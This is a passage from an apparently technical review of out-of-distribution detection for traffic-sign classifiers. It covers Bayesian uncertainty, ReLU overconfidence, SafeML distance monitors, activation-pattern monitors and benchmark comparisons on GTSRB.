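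Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) explain in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* that, for this approach to detect unfamiliar inputs, the sampled networks must agree on inputs from the training distribution and disagree on inputs from outside it. Training produces the agreement because it favours weights that predict the training labels, but the disagreement is only an assumption. Henning and colleagues add that researchers often test new Bayesian methods on unfamiliar images, which gives the false impression that an exact posterior would be good at detecting them.

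### Scores that keep growing

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, explain mathematically why confidence can extend far beyond the training data. Their argument concerns networks built from ReLU units, the most common kind. A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so for any given picture each unit is either on or off. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula for the class scores:

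$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

Here $V$ has a row for each class and a column for each input value, and $a$ holds a constant for each class. A different image may switch on different units, which can change $V$ and $a$. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into regions, each with its own formula. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

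Suppose one input value grows without limit while the others stay fixed. The input moves along a straight line from region to region. It can't return to a region it has left, because each region is convex. The number of regions is finite, so the input eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each class score changes at a constant rate, given by an entry in $V$. Unless that entry is zero, the score goes to plus or minus infinity.

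In an invented example with two classes, the score for "speed limit 30" is $2 + 0.5x$ and the score for "speed limit 80" is $1 + 0.2x$:

| Input value $x$ | Score for "30" | Score for "80" | Softmax for "30" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 17 | 7 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 |
| 100 | 52 | 21 | practically 1 | practically 0 |

If the training data contained no values above 10, the network would be most certain where it had no evidence. Ulmer and Cinà prove that, for a single network, one class ends up with all the probability if no two class scores change at exactly the same rate. Hein and colleagues proved a similar result in 2019 for inputs whose values all grow together.

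Far from the training data, the prediction of each sampled network approaches a fixed value, so the usual measures of uncertainty (the highest softmax score, the variance between networks, predictive entropy and mutual information) level off too. These values can still indicate high uncertainty. If five sampled networks all assign a probability near 1 to "30", mutual information is close to 0. If three do so for "30" and two for "80", it is about 0.67 nats, close to the maximum for two classes, and a threshold would easily flag the image. The theorem therefore rules out uncertainty that keeps rising with distance from the training data, but it doesn't show that an ensemble's uncertainty is low far from that data. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the final level depends on the disagreement between the networks.

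A standard toy problem, two interlocking crescents of points, illustrates the theorem. Single networks, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large areas of constant certainty far from the points. Still, mutual information tended to be lowest around the training data, as it should be. Certainty far from the points was less uniform for an ensemble whose training encourages its members to differ.

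Pictures satisfy only some of the theorem's assumptions:

| Assumption | Does it hold for sign pictures? |
|---|---|
| The network is linear in pieces | Yes, with ReLU units and max pooling. Ulmer and Cinà leave GELU, a smoother unit, as an open question |
| An input value can grow without limit | No, because pixel values have a fixed range |
| Every input value affects every class score in the final region | Not always, because pooling or switched-off units can cancel a pixel's effect |
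| The system uses one of the four usual measures | Usually |

The most serious gap between the theorem and real images is that pixel values have a fixed range. A pixel at half the maximum brightness can only double, and one pixel among 4,800 numbers has little influence. The theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow to infinity, so strictly speaking it proves nothing about any picture a camera can take. It applies more directly to measurements such as laboratory values, and a problem involving medical records prompted the work.

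The mechanism can still operate within the pixel range because softmax saturates at modest score gaps. If the constants for two classes are equal, doubling every pixel value within the same region doubles the gap between their scores. The leading class's softmax score rises, as it did when the scores were tripled, although the picture contains no new information about the sign. But the same formula shrinks the gap when a picture gets darker, so it can't explain the overconfident predictions on nearly black signs in Bodin and Meding's tests. On a black picture, the scores depend on the constants, and nothing in training on daytime signs would push those toward sensible values.

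### What the prior allows

Henning and colleagues argue that approximating the posterior better, through better sampling, would not fix these failures. They begin with a thought experiment. Suppose the prior allows only two functions, which give different answers on every possible input, and one of them is correct. A little training data is enough to identify the correct one. The posterior then has no uncertainty left on any input, familiar or not, so its uncertainty can't be used to detect unfamiliar inputs, even though Bayes' rule was applied exactly.

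A real network can represent a huge number of functions, but its design and the prior over its weights together make some much more probable than others. Far from the training data, the resulting prior over functions largely determines how much the sampled networks differ.

To study the effect without approximations, Henning and colleagues used infinitely wide networks. With a suitable prior over the weights, such a network becomes a Gaussian process, for which the exact posterior can be calculated if the answer is a number rather than a class. A Gaussian process has a kernel $k(x, x')$, which states how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related before any data come in. After training on inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the variance at a new input $x_*$ is

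$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*, x_i)$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the data and on the new input. The left-hand term is the uncertainty before training, and the sum is what the training data remove.

The radial basis function (RBF) kernel depends only on distance:

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

The variance before training is then 1 everywhere, and training data reduce it only nearby, as desired. With a single exact measurement, the variance is 0 at the measured point, 0.63 at a distance of one length scale $l$, and 0.9999 at three length scales.

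With other kernels, the variance can stay low even far from the data. Suppose the prior allows only straight lines through the origin, which corresponds to the kernel $k(x, x') = xx'$. One exact measurement at any point other than the origin fixes the slope, so the variance falls to zero everywhere. If the true function isn't such a line, the model will make some wrong predictions with complete certainty.

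Common network designs fall between these extremes. For a two-layer ReLU network, Henning and colleagues found that the uncertainty before training varied across inputs and that the kernel didn't reflect the distance between them. On a toy dataset of two clusters, the exact uncertainty followed the data much less closely than with the RBF kernel. They then sampled finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but slow form of Markov chain Monte Carlo. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty resembled that of the infinite networks, so approximate inference alone can't explain the problem.

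D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, extended the work to small pictures. They trained an infinitely wide ReLU network on 1,000 pictures of two handwritten digits and tested it on new pictures of the same digits and on pictures of clothing. The least uncertain clothing picture had much lower uncertainty than the most uncertain digit picture. This shows that the two groups' uncertainties overlap, but not by how much.

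They also gave one network two different priors over its weights. Both versions fitted the training data well, but their uncertainties differed greatly away from that data. An engineer who chooses between priors by accuracy on familiar signs could not detect this difference. Some methods can build a desired behaviour into the prior, but the engineer must specify in advance the inputs on which it should hold, and unfamiliar inputs are hard to list.

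For the same reason, no collection of test pictures can cover everything unfamiliar. D'Angelo and Henning suggest generating inputs for which the network has low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. For a sign classifier, a program would search for pictures on which all the sampled networks agree, and people would check whether those pictures show signs. This method worked on toy data with an RBF kernel. For most networks, they expect the search to find inputs that look nothing like the training data.

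### How many unfamiliar pictures get through?

Theory shows that uncertainty can fail on unfamiliar images, but experiments are needed to measure how often it does. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2020) compared several leading uncertainty methods on image classification, using measures that reflect the needs of safety-critical systems. They found that the methods could detect some unfamiliar inputs with a reasonable loss in overall accuracy, but concluded that uncertainty alone isn't sufficient for reliable detection.

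Larger tests since then support this conclusion. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 14 networks trained on ImageNet. They used scores from a single network, such as the highest softmax score and the entropy, and set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the thresholds also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar pictures. On pictures of striped textures, the scores did no better than chance.

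The ensembles in Bodin and Meding's thesis accepted far fewer unlisted signs, about 8%, but those tests averaged eleven frames and included destination boards, which look very different from speed limit signs.

Ensembles help somewhat, as they did in the ImageNet benchmark by Hofman and colleagues. Evidential models were among the worst there, although they are designed to represent this kind of ignorance. The unfamiliar pictures in that benchmark were very different from the training classes. A weight limit sign that resembles a speed limit sign is harder to recognize as unfamiliar, so the ensembles' gain may not carry over to it. D'Angelo and Henning cite earlier experiments in which Bayesian networks were often only marginally better at detecting unfamiliar inputs than networks without any model uncertainty.

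### Building distance into the score

If ReLU networks are confident far from the data because their scores keep growing, one remedy is a network whose scores stop growing. An RBF network computes each class score as

$$f(x) = \sum_{j} w_j \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - \mu_j\|^2}{2\sigma_g^2}\right) + b$$

where the $\mu_j$ are centres in the space of inputs. Each term is large near its centre and fades with distance. Far from all the centres, only the constant $b$ remains. If the constants are equal for all 43 classes, every class then gets a probability of 1/43, which a threshold catches at once.

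Such a network also behaves much like a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel if it has a wide layer and a suitable prior. D'Angelo and Henning confirmed this on toy data, where networks with cosine units did equally well or better. The RBF network's uncertainty faded towards the edges of the plot because few centres lie that far out, so the sampled networks make similar predictions there.

Images raise a further difficulty because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar they are. Moving a sign three pixels to the left changes thousands of pixel values, while changing a 3 to an 8 may alter only a few dozen. D'Angelo and Henning therefore expect the link between uncertainty and training data density to weaken badly as the number of input values grows.

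Distance-aware networks are designed so that uncertainty depends on how far an input is from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà list them among the promising remedies, citing 2020 work by Liu and colleagues. For images, the useful distance is the one between internal features, the numbers that the network computes just before its class scores. This works only if the earlier layers give different kinds of image different features, but ordinary training optimizes them only to separate the training classes.

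Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested on dogs. They measured detection by the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar picture gets a higher score than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Scoring each picture by the distance of its features from those of the training classes gave 0.537, because the features of dogs largely coincided with those of cats. The network had learned to tell cats from trucks, which doesn't require features that distinguish cats from dogs.

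A simple classifier was trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures to find out how much better any method could do with the same features. A real detector couldn't be trained this way. Even with the largest network tested, which was pre-trained on an internet-sized collection, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 0.95 on the unfamiliar pictures most like ImageNet's. Distance measures did worse still, partly because they include many features that don't help distinguish unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. Keeping only the most relevant features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar pictures, and features chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

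These experiments used ordinary classifiers, not networks trained to preserve distances, so they don't show that distance-aware networks fail. They do show that such a network must register details that don't help it tell apart the speed limits in its training set. A sign classifier can separate "30" from "80" by the digits alone, but to place a weight limit far from both, its features must also register the small "t" after the number.

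### Is uncertainty the right quantity?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that researchers have been using the wrong quantity to detect unfamiliar pictures. A classifier's uncertainty concerns which of its classes a picture belongs to, while detection depends on whether the picture belongs to any of them. A network can therefore be unsure about a familiar sign, such as a speed limit, because the picture is blurred. It can also be confident about a sharp picture of an unfamiliar sign, such as a weight limit. If the picture's features match those of "speed limit 30", all the sampled networks may agree on that answer, as they did on the misread picture in the three-picture example.

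They tested the first kind of failure on ImageNet pictures that show objects from several classes. These pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, but more than one label fits each of them, so a network's prediction can reasonably be uncertain. When all the familiar pictures were of this kind, the AUROC for distinguishing them from unfamiliar pictures was only about 0.6.

Defenders of probabilistic networks can reply that these scores mix data uncertainty with model uncertainty. Mutual information is meant to exclude uncertainty from blur and ambiguity, so it should be better at detecting unfamiliar images. Henning and colleagues recommend using only the disagreement between sampled networks for this purpose.

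Li and colleagues argue that model uncertainty does not measure how unfamiliar an image is, because it shrinks as training data accumulate. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, in *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, likewise note that it would be zero if the full data distribution were available. But even a network that had seen every possible picture of its 43 classes, and so had no model uncertainty, could still be shown an unfamiliar image, such as a weight-limit sign outside those classes.

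To illustrate this, a Bayesian last layer was trained on features from an existing network to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As training pictures were added, the uncertainty about the weights shrank and the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it performed about as well as an ordinary network.

The argument is strong for that setup but less general than it sounds. Every layer except the last was fixed, so relatively few weights were uncertain, and the data could determine them quickly. In a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, by contrast, unlimited data in one region do not reduce the uncertainty elsewhere. Whether model uncertainty disappears on unfamiliar images therefore depends on the prior over functions as well as the amount of data. In commonly used designs, neither gives much reason to expect the uncertainty to remain.

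Model uncertainty seems more useful when there is little training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four ordinary ones on handwritten digits and small photographs. With 5,000 training pictures or fewer, the Bayesian scores outperformed the corresponding ordinary ones. GTSRB is much larger, but its rarest class comes from only seven physical signs. A probabilistic CNN might therefore be suitably unsure about an unfamiliar picture that resembles a rare class. The sampled networks are more likely to agree on a picture that resembles a common speed limit sign, because those classes have far more examples.

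Detecting unfamiliar images also conflicts with classifying them correctly. D'Angelo and Henning fitted two Gaussian processes to data from a repeating pattern, one with an RBF kernel and the other with a kernel that assumes repetition. The second model had about half the test error (0.014 against 0.029, with wide error margins), but its uncertainty, unlike the first model's, did not rise away from the data. Its predictions there came from its prior, which was right in this case.

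Image classifiers contain assumptions of the same kind. The design of a CNN makes a sign's position matter little, and engineers train it on altered pictures so that lighting and noise matter less. Li and colleagues point out that using the same predictions to detect such changes conflicts with this design. Ideally, the network should classify a Belgian speed limit sign correctly and with high confidence even if it looks slightly different from a German one, so it would be wrong to require high uncertainty for that sign. Schwaiger and colleagues require high uncertainty on every unfamiliar input, but they have in mind inputs that the network can't classify correctly, such as a sign of a new class.

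Outlier exposure is a way to make a network less confident about unfamiliar images. During training, the network also sees images from an outside collection and is trained to assign equal probability to every class for each of them. Li and colleagues tried this on small photographs and found that it improved detection on most collections of unfamiliar classes, but not on handwritten digits. It also reduced accuracy on familiar classes, and accuracy on altered images of those classes fell by more than 10%. A sign classifier trained this way might reject more advertisements but misread more signs in the rain.

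A more direct remedy is to add an "anything else" class and train the network on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They consider the approach unrealistic for autonomous driving, where unfamiliar inputs are different every time.

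Sign recognition may be an easier case than driving as a whole because the signs most likely to cause a dangerous confusion, such as weight and height limits, have standard designs that an engineer can look up and photograph. The synthetic German dataset has 168 classes that GTSRB lacks, which could serve as training examples. Training on them could teach a network to recognize the small "t" on a weight limit, but it wouldn't teach the network to be unsure about a foreign sign or a round advertisement that resembles a speed limit.

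## What do distribution-shift detectors measure, and what do they miss?

A distribution-shift detector compares new pictures with the training pictures and warns when they differ too much. It could in principle catch a foreign sign or a round advertisement that a probabilistic CNN classifies with certainty. Schwaiger and colleagues found that uncertainty alone isn't enough to detect unfamiliar inputs, which is a good reason to add a detector. But a detector responds only to the kind of difference it measures, and pictures can differ in many ways.

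SafeML is a family of detectors based on statistical distances. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues introduced it in *SafeML* (2020), and researchers have since tried it several times on GTSRB. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which adapts the method to quantum machine learning, describes SafeML as one of the few techniques cited in standards such as DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning.

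### From pixel values to a warning

For each class, SafeML stores an empirical cumulative distribution function (ECDF) of every feature in the training images, such as the brightness of a pixel. An ECDF gives the share of values at or below any chosen value. In use, SafeML collects new images in a buffer, and the classifier labels them. SafeML then compares their ECDFs with the stored ones for the predicted class, because the true class is unknown.

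Suppose the training data contain only four brightness values, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A dark image has the values 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2.

| Brightness range | Training ECDF | Dark image's ECDF | Gap | Width × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

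The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two curves, which is the sum of the last column, 0.35. For two sets of equal size $n$, one can also sort both and pair the values in order:

$$W = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|x_{(i)} - y_{(i)}\big| = \frac{0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.6}{4} = 0.35$$

This is the average change in brightness needed to turn one set into the other by the cheapest route.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap, here 0.75. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the two sets stop overlapping, while the Wasserstein distance keeps growing as they move apart. SafeML can also use several other distances, including Cramér–von Mises, which adds up squared gaps.

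A distance above zero may be due to chance, so the program also computes a p-value by bootstrapping. It draws many new sets from the training values, with replacement, and counts how often they lie at least as far from the training data as the new picture does. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, write this as

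$$p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\big[\,W(X^*_b, X_{\text{train}}) \ge W(\hat X, X_{\text{train}})\,\big]$$

where $\hat X$ is the new data, $X^*_b$ is one of the $B$ resampled sets, and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise.

With four training values, there are only 256 possible draws of four, so we can count them all. The most extreme draws, such as 0.2 four times, lie 0.30 from the training data. None reaches the dark image's distance of 0.35, so that image has a p-value of 0. A slightly dim image with values 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 lies 0.20 from the training data. Of the 256 draws, 32 are at least that far away, so the p-value is 0.125 and the dimness could easily be chance.

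Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues, in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, added this bootstrap step when they applied SafeML to GTSRB. They used 1,000 resamples and kept only distances with p-values below 0.05. They then used these distances to estimate the classifier's accuracy for five safety-critical classes. The Wasserstein distance gave the best estimate for three of the five. For the yield sign, a simple confidence interval of the kind used in uncertainty wrappers did better.

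The last step is to compare the distance with thresholds. If the distance is small enough, the vehicle accepts the reading. If it is slightly too large, the vehicle can collect more pictures or consult a map or nearby vehicles. If it is far too large, the driver takes over. Aslansefat and colleagues used a buffer of 15 pictures but left the buffer size and the thresholds to safety experts. They assume the driver has time to react, and they acknowledge that a buffered method may respond too slowly to a sudden change.

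### Shuffled pixels

The distance in the example depends on which brightness values occur, not where they occur. The four training values can fill a 2-by-2 picture in 24 ways, and the distance between any two arrangements is zero. Shuffling the pixels of a stop sign produces meaningless red and white speckle with the same pixel statistics as the sign.

Pooled pixel values change with lighting, contrast and colour but hardly at all with a sign's meaning, so detectors that rely on them can miss differences between real signs as well as shuffled ones. A "30" and an "80" differ only in the shape of some black strokes, so their brightness values are nearly the same. This is also true of a weight limit that looks like a speed limit.

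Aslansefat and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing each pixel position separately across many pictures. In their maps for the 60 km/h sign, the largest differences were in the middle, and the bootstrap step removed most of the background. This comparison would detect shuffling, because a position that is usually white would often turn black.

Comparing each pixel position separately still misses how pixels vary together. Suppose two pixels are both black in half of the training pictures and both white in the other half. In half of the new pictures, the first is black and the second is white, and in the other half the reverse is true. Each pixel is still black in half of the pictures, so both distances are zero, yet no new picture matches any training picture at those two positions. The test is also sensitive to alignment, so a familiar sign that sits a few pixels further left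 can look like a distribution shift.

### How many signs does a monitor need?

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), in *Keep your Distance*, looked for a systematic way to choose the buffer size and the threshold. They chose the buffer size using power analysis, which calculates how many samples a test needs to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. In their example, which used simulated driving data and classifiers that distinguished safe, moderate and dangerous driving styles, the calculation gave at most 91 samples. They added a 30% margin and settled on 120, or four seconds of simulation at 30 frames a second.

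They started the threshold at the typical distance between misclassified data and the training data, then raised it in small steps. At each step they counted the alarms on batches that were entirely misclassified and on batches that were 80% correctly classified. This worked reasonably well for the moderate driving style, except with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For the dangerous style, the trade-off between correct and false alarms was much worse.

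The 120 samples and those thresholds don't apply to signs. On GTSRB, the classifier was right 99.73% of the time, which left too few errors to study, so the team excluded one class from training, and accuracy fell to 97.5%. They measured distances between features from the network's last layer. Misread signs lay further from the training data than correctly read ones, and the difference grew with the number of signs. A suitable threshold could separate the two groups completely, but the paper only plots this result and doesn't recommend a number of signs.

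The groups were easier to separate than ordinary batches would be, because each contained only correct or only incorrect classifications, and most of the misclassified signs came from the excluded class. At 97.5% accuracy, an ordinary batch of 50 signs would contain one or two errors, and detecting those is much harder than detecting a batch made up entirely of errors.

Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, tested mixed batches and chose a batch size of 50 signs, based on a version of power analysis that doesn't assume any particular distribution. They avoid raw pixels because a single pixel isn't a representative feature of an image. Instead, their program takes 100 values from the last layer of the classifier and reduces them to 11 combinations that retain at least 85% of the variation. It measures a distance for each combination and averages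 the distances. In their plots, these features separated familiar from corrupted pictures more clearly than pixels did.

The later method also replaces the yes-or-no warning with an estimated error rate for the batch. To calibrate it, the team built batches that ranged from all signs read correctly to all misread, and fitted a curve that converts distance to error rate. They added fog and frost to the calibration pictures, then tested the monitor on the same corruptions and on others. The monitor rejected any batch with an estimated error rate above 50%.

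| Corruptions in the test | Distance | Batches rejected | Rejected wrongly | Bad batches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog and frost | Cramér–von Mises | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Fog and frost | Wasserstein | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| Frost and snow | Cramér–von Mises | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Frost and snow | Wasserstein | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| Motion blur and defocus | Cramér–von Mises | 15 | 7 | 0 |
| Motion blur and defocus | Wasserstein | 16 | 8 | 0 |

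The monitor caught most of the bad batches, even with corruptions that were absent from its calibration, but at least half of its rejections were wrong when it used the Wasserstein distance. Each test contained only eight or nine bad batches, so a difference of one or two batches between distance measures means little.

The experiment also showed that a threshold chosen for one kind of shift can work poorly on another. The team had chosen thresholds in the 2022 work using an excluded class, and now applied them to signs with fog and frost, with a stricter limit of 40% errors. The Cramér–von Mises threshold rejected no batches and missed 104 bad ones. The Wasserstein threshold rejected 517 batches, 353 of them wrongly. Even after retuning, every distance missed at least 100 bad batches. The new estimate with the Cramér–von Mises distance rejected 125 batches, 16 of them wrongly, and missed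 23 bad ones. Two years later, *Q-SafeML* still described threshold tuning as a challenge.

A detector that uses the network's features can't detect anything the network has learned to ignore, even though, as Farhad and colleagues point out, the network serves only as a feature extractor. If a sign classifier gives a weight limit nearly the same features as a speed limit, as Li and colleagues' network did with dogs and cats, this kind of SafeML will miss the difference for the same reason the classifier does.

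### One picture or fifty?

A batch test checks whether a set of recent images, taken together, could have come from the same distribution as the training images. It doesn't assess whether the prediction for a single sign is reliable enough for an approaching car to act on.

Suppose a monitor's only feature is the average brightness of each picture. One very dark sign in a batch of 50 can change the batch's ECDF by at most 0.02 at any point, but chance alone gives an ordinary batch of 50 a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of about 0.19 or more one time in 20. The monitor therefore can't distinguish the dark sign from chance variation, although it may be the sign the car misreads. If every sign is slightly darker than usual, perhaps because the camera is ageing, each picture looks normal on its own. The monitor will still detect the shift in a large enough batch, even if the classifier reads every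 sign correctly.

Batch tests suit slow changes such as a worn sensor, a new season or a new country. They are a poor guide to a single reading, partly because filling the buffer takes time. At the frame rate of the sequences that Meding and colleagues used, collecting 50 frames takes about three seconds, but most would show the same sign and so add little independent evidence. Collecting images of 50 different signs, or even 15 different speed-limit signs showing 60, could take a long drive.

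Arshadizadeh and colleagues, who built SafeML into a platooning controller, tested single images instead, treating each image's pixels as the sample and computing a p-value for each of the three colours. By their formula, the monitor flags an image if any of the three p-values is 0.01 or lower. Even if the p-values were accurate, three tests at 1% each could flag up to 3% of familiar images.

The paper applies the test mainly to signs that its CNN misread. In two examples, a 70 sign read as 60 and an 80 sign read as 120, the p-value was 0.0000 for all three colours. The 70 sign was very dark and partly covered. These results are encouraging, but they need a comparison with correctly read signs. The paper lists two cases in which the monitor flagged a correctly read 80 sign, but gives no false-alarm rate.

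That rate could be high, depending on what the program resamples. Suppose half of a class's training pictures have a uniform brightness of 0.4 and the other half 0.6. Every picture then lies 0.1 from the pooled pixels of the class. If the bootstrap draws 900 pixels from the pool, about half will have each brightness, and the resampled set will typically lie only about 0.003 away. Every training picture would then get a p-value of practically 0 and count as unfamiliar. If the bootstrap instead draws whole pictures, each lies 0.1 away and the p-value is 1. Only drawing whole pictures makes sense for a test on one image, because the pixels of a picture share its lighting and are far from independent.

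### Which units switched on?

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, designed a monitor that works on single pictures and needs no statistical distance. It records which ReLU units in a layer near the output are on or off. After training, it runs the training pictures through the network again and stores the pattern of every correctly classified picture, separately for each class. In use, it warns that a decision has no precedent in training if the new picture's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

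Requiring an exact match would be too strict, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in at most $\gamma$ units. With $\gamma$ = 1, a stored pattern of 1011 also covers 1001. For GTSRB, Cheng and colleagues monitored the 21 units, a quarter of the layer, that most influenced the class score. These units have about 2.1 million possible patterns, and with $\gamma$ = 3 each stored pattern covers 1,562 of them. The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure that makes the lookup fast.

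The GTSRB monitor was built only for the stop sign. The published percentages all convert to whole numbers of pictures out of 240, giving the following counts.

| Units allowed to differ ($\gamma$) | Pictures with a warning | Of those, misclassified | Probable counts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% | 8 of 79 | 71 |
| 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% | 7 of 36 | 29 |
| 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% | 7 of 17 | 10 |
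| 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% | 6 of 11 | 5 |

At the widest setting, the monitor warned on only 4.58% of ordinary inputs, and 6 of those 11 warnings were for misclassified pictures. Widening the zone from 0 to 3 removed 66 false alarms, and the monitor missed only two more errors. That is a very good trade-off, but it rests on only a few pictures. The true share of warnings that are for errors could plausibly be anywhere between about 23% and 83%. Cheng and colleagues also chose $\gamma$ by looking at this kind of validation result, so new pictures might give a less favourable one.

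All these pictures came from the same source as the training data, so the experiment measured how well the monitor finds errors when there is no shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest that frequent warnings would alert developers to a shift. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on GTSRB.

They stress that any pattern the monitor reports as unseen is guaranteed to be outside the stored zone. This guarantee matters to engineers who have to certify the monitor, because it doesn't depend on probabilities. However, a warning doesn't guarantee that the classifier is wrong, and the absence of one guarantees even less. An on-off pattern leaves out how strongly each unit responds, so an input can move arbitrarily far through a region where the same units stay on without changing its pattern. This monitor would therefore give no warning exactly where, in Ulmer and Cinà's account, the scores keep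 growing.

### Three monitors on 79 datasets

Most developers test their own monitor on a few kinds of unusual data. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) compared three existing monitors on the same 79 datasets. These covered five kinds of unusual data: new classes, noise, severe sensor failures, shifts such as snow or rotation, and adversarial attacks. The familiar images came from GTSRB or CIFAR-10, and the classifier was a small CNN with about 100,000 weights.

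Each monitor checks a different part of the classifier. ALOOC tries to reconstruct the input and warns if the reconstruction is poor. Outside-the-box, which is related to the activation-pattern monitor, stores the range of activation values seen in training and warns if a new picture falls outside it. ODIN slightly changes the input and rescales the softmax scores to make unfamiliar pictures easier to detect, then warns if the highest score is too low.

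The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines the four possible outcomes of a warning system:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Here $TP$ counts unusual pictures with a warning, $TN$ familiar pictures without one, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ misses. An MCC of 1 means the monitor is always right, and an MCC of 0 means it does no better than chance. A monitor that warns about almost every picture catches all the unusual ones but scores close to 0.

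| Unusual pictures mixed with German signs | ALOOC | Outside-the-box | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian signs | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Photographs of animals and vehicles | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Adversarial alterations | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Rotated signs | 0.00 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Heavy snow | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Heavy fog | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the monitors are no more accurate than a random one. No monitor was significantly better than the others across the datasets. On ordinary German signs, adding a monitor lowered the whole system's MCC from 0.96 to between 0.50 and 0.64, because it rejected so many correct readings. The monitors also took about 96% of the combined computing time.

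ALOOC on heavy snow is the clear exception, but that result is odd. ALOOC wrongly flagged none of the familiar pictures in the snow test but 93% in the fog test. Both tests drew their familiar pictures from GTSRB, and the added snow or fog shouldn't affect those. Unless the settings changed between the tests, the false-alarm rates should have been similar, so the 0.81 needs confirmation.

The benchmark may also understate how well ODIN can work. The team set ODIN's threshold at 0.0237, the lowest score it had given a training image, which should have made false alarms rare. Yet ODIN flagged at least 99% of the familiar German signs in the tests with Belgian signs and with other objects. With 43 classes, the lowest possible top score is 1/43, or 0.0233, and ODIN's rescaling pushes all scores close to that value, so a tiny error in the threshold can change almost every decision. MCC measures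 the monitor together with its threshold, which is fair for a finished product but can't show whether a better threshold would have made ODIN effective.

The Belgian test also penalises some sensible decisions. The benchmark counts every Belgian sign as a new class and marks a monitor wrong for accepting one, even a recognisable speed limit. But many Belgian signs have a German counterpart, and Postovan and Erașcu's best network on German signs read most of these correctly.

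### Should a monitor catch shifts or errors?

Some researchers give a monitor credit for catching wrong predictions, and others for catching unusual inputs, whether or not the classifier gets them right. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) address this disagreement by scoring the same monitors both ways, using CIFAR-10 photographs with altered brightness.

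Both monitors flagged unusual combinations of features. One took its features from the classifier, and the other from an autoencoder, a separate network trained to reproduce its input. The autoencoder version was much better at detecting images with altered brightness. But when used to catch the classifier's errors, it rejected more correct predictions, which makes sense because the autoencoder has no information about what the classifier predicts.

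Their published scores can be converted into the share of wrong and right predictions that each monitor refused:

| Monitor's features | Wrong predictions refused | Right predictions refused |
|---|---|---|
| From the autoencoder | 57% | 45% |
| From the classifier | 23% | 23% |

The monitor on the classifier's features was no better at catching errors than rejecting pictures at random, and the autoencoder version was only a little better. Guerin and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the scoring and didn't try to find the best ones. Still, the figures show that a detector can respond to a real change in the pictures yet be nearly useless for deciding which readings to reject.

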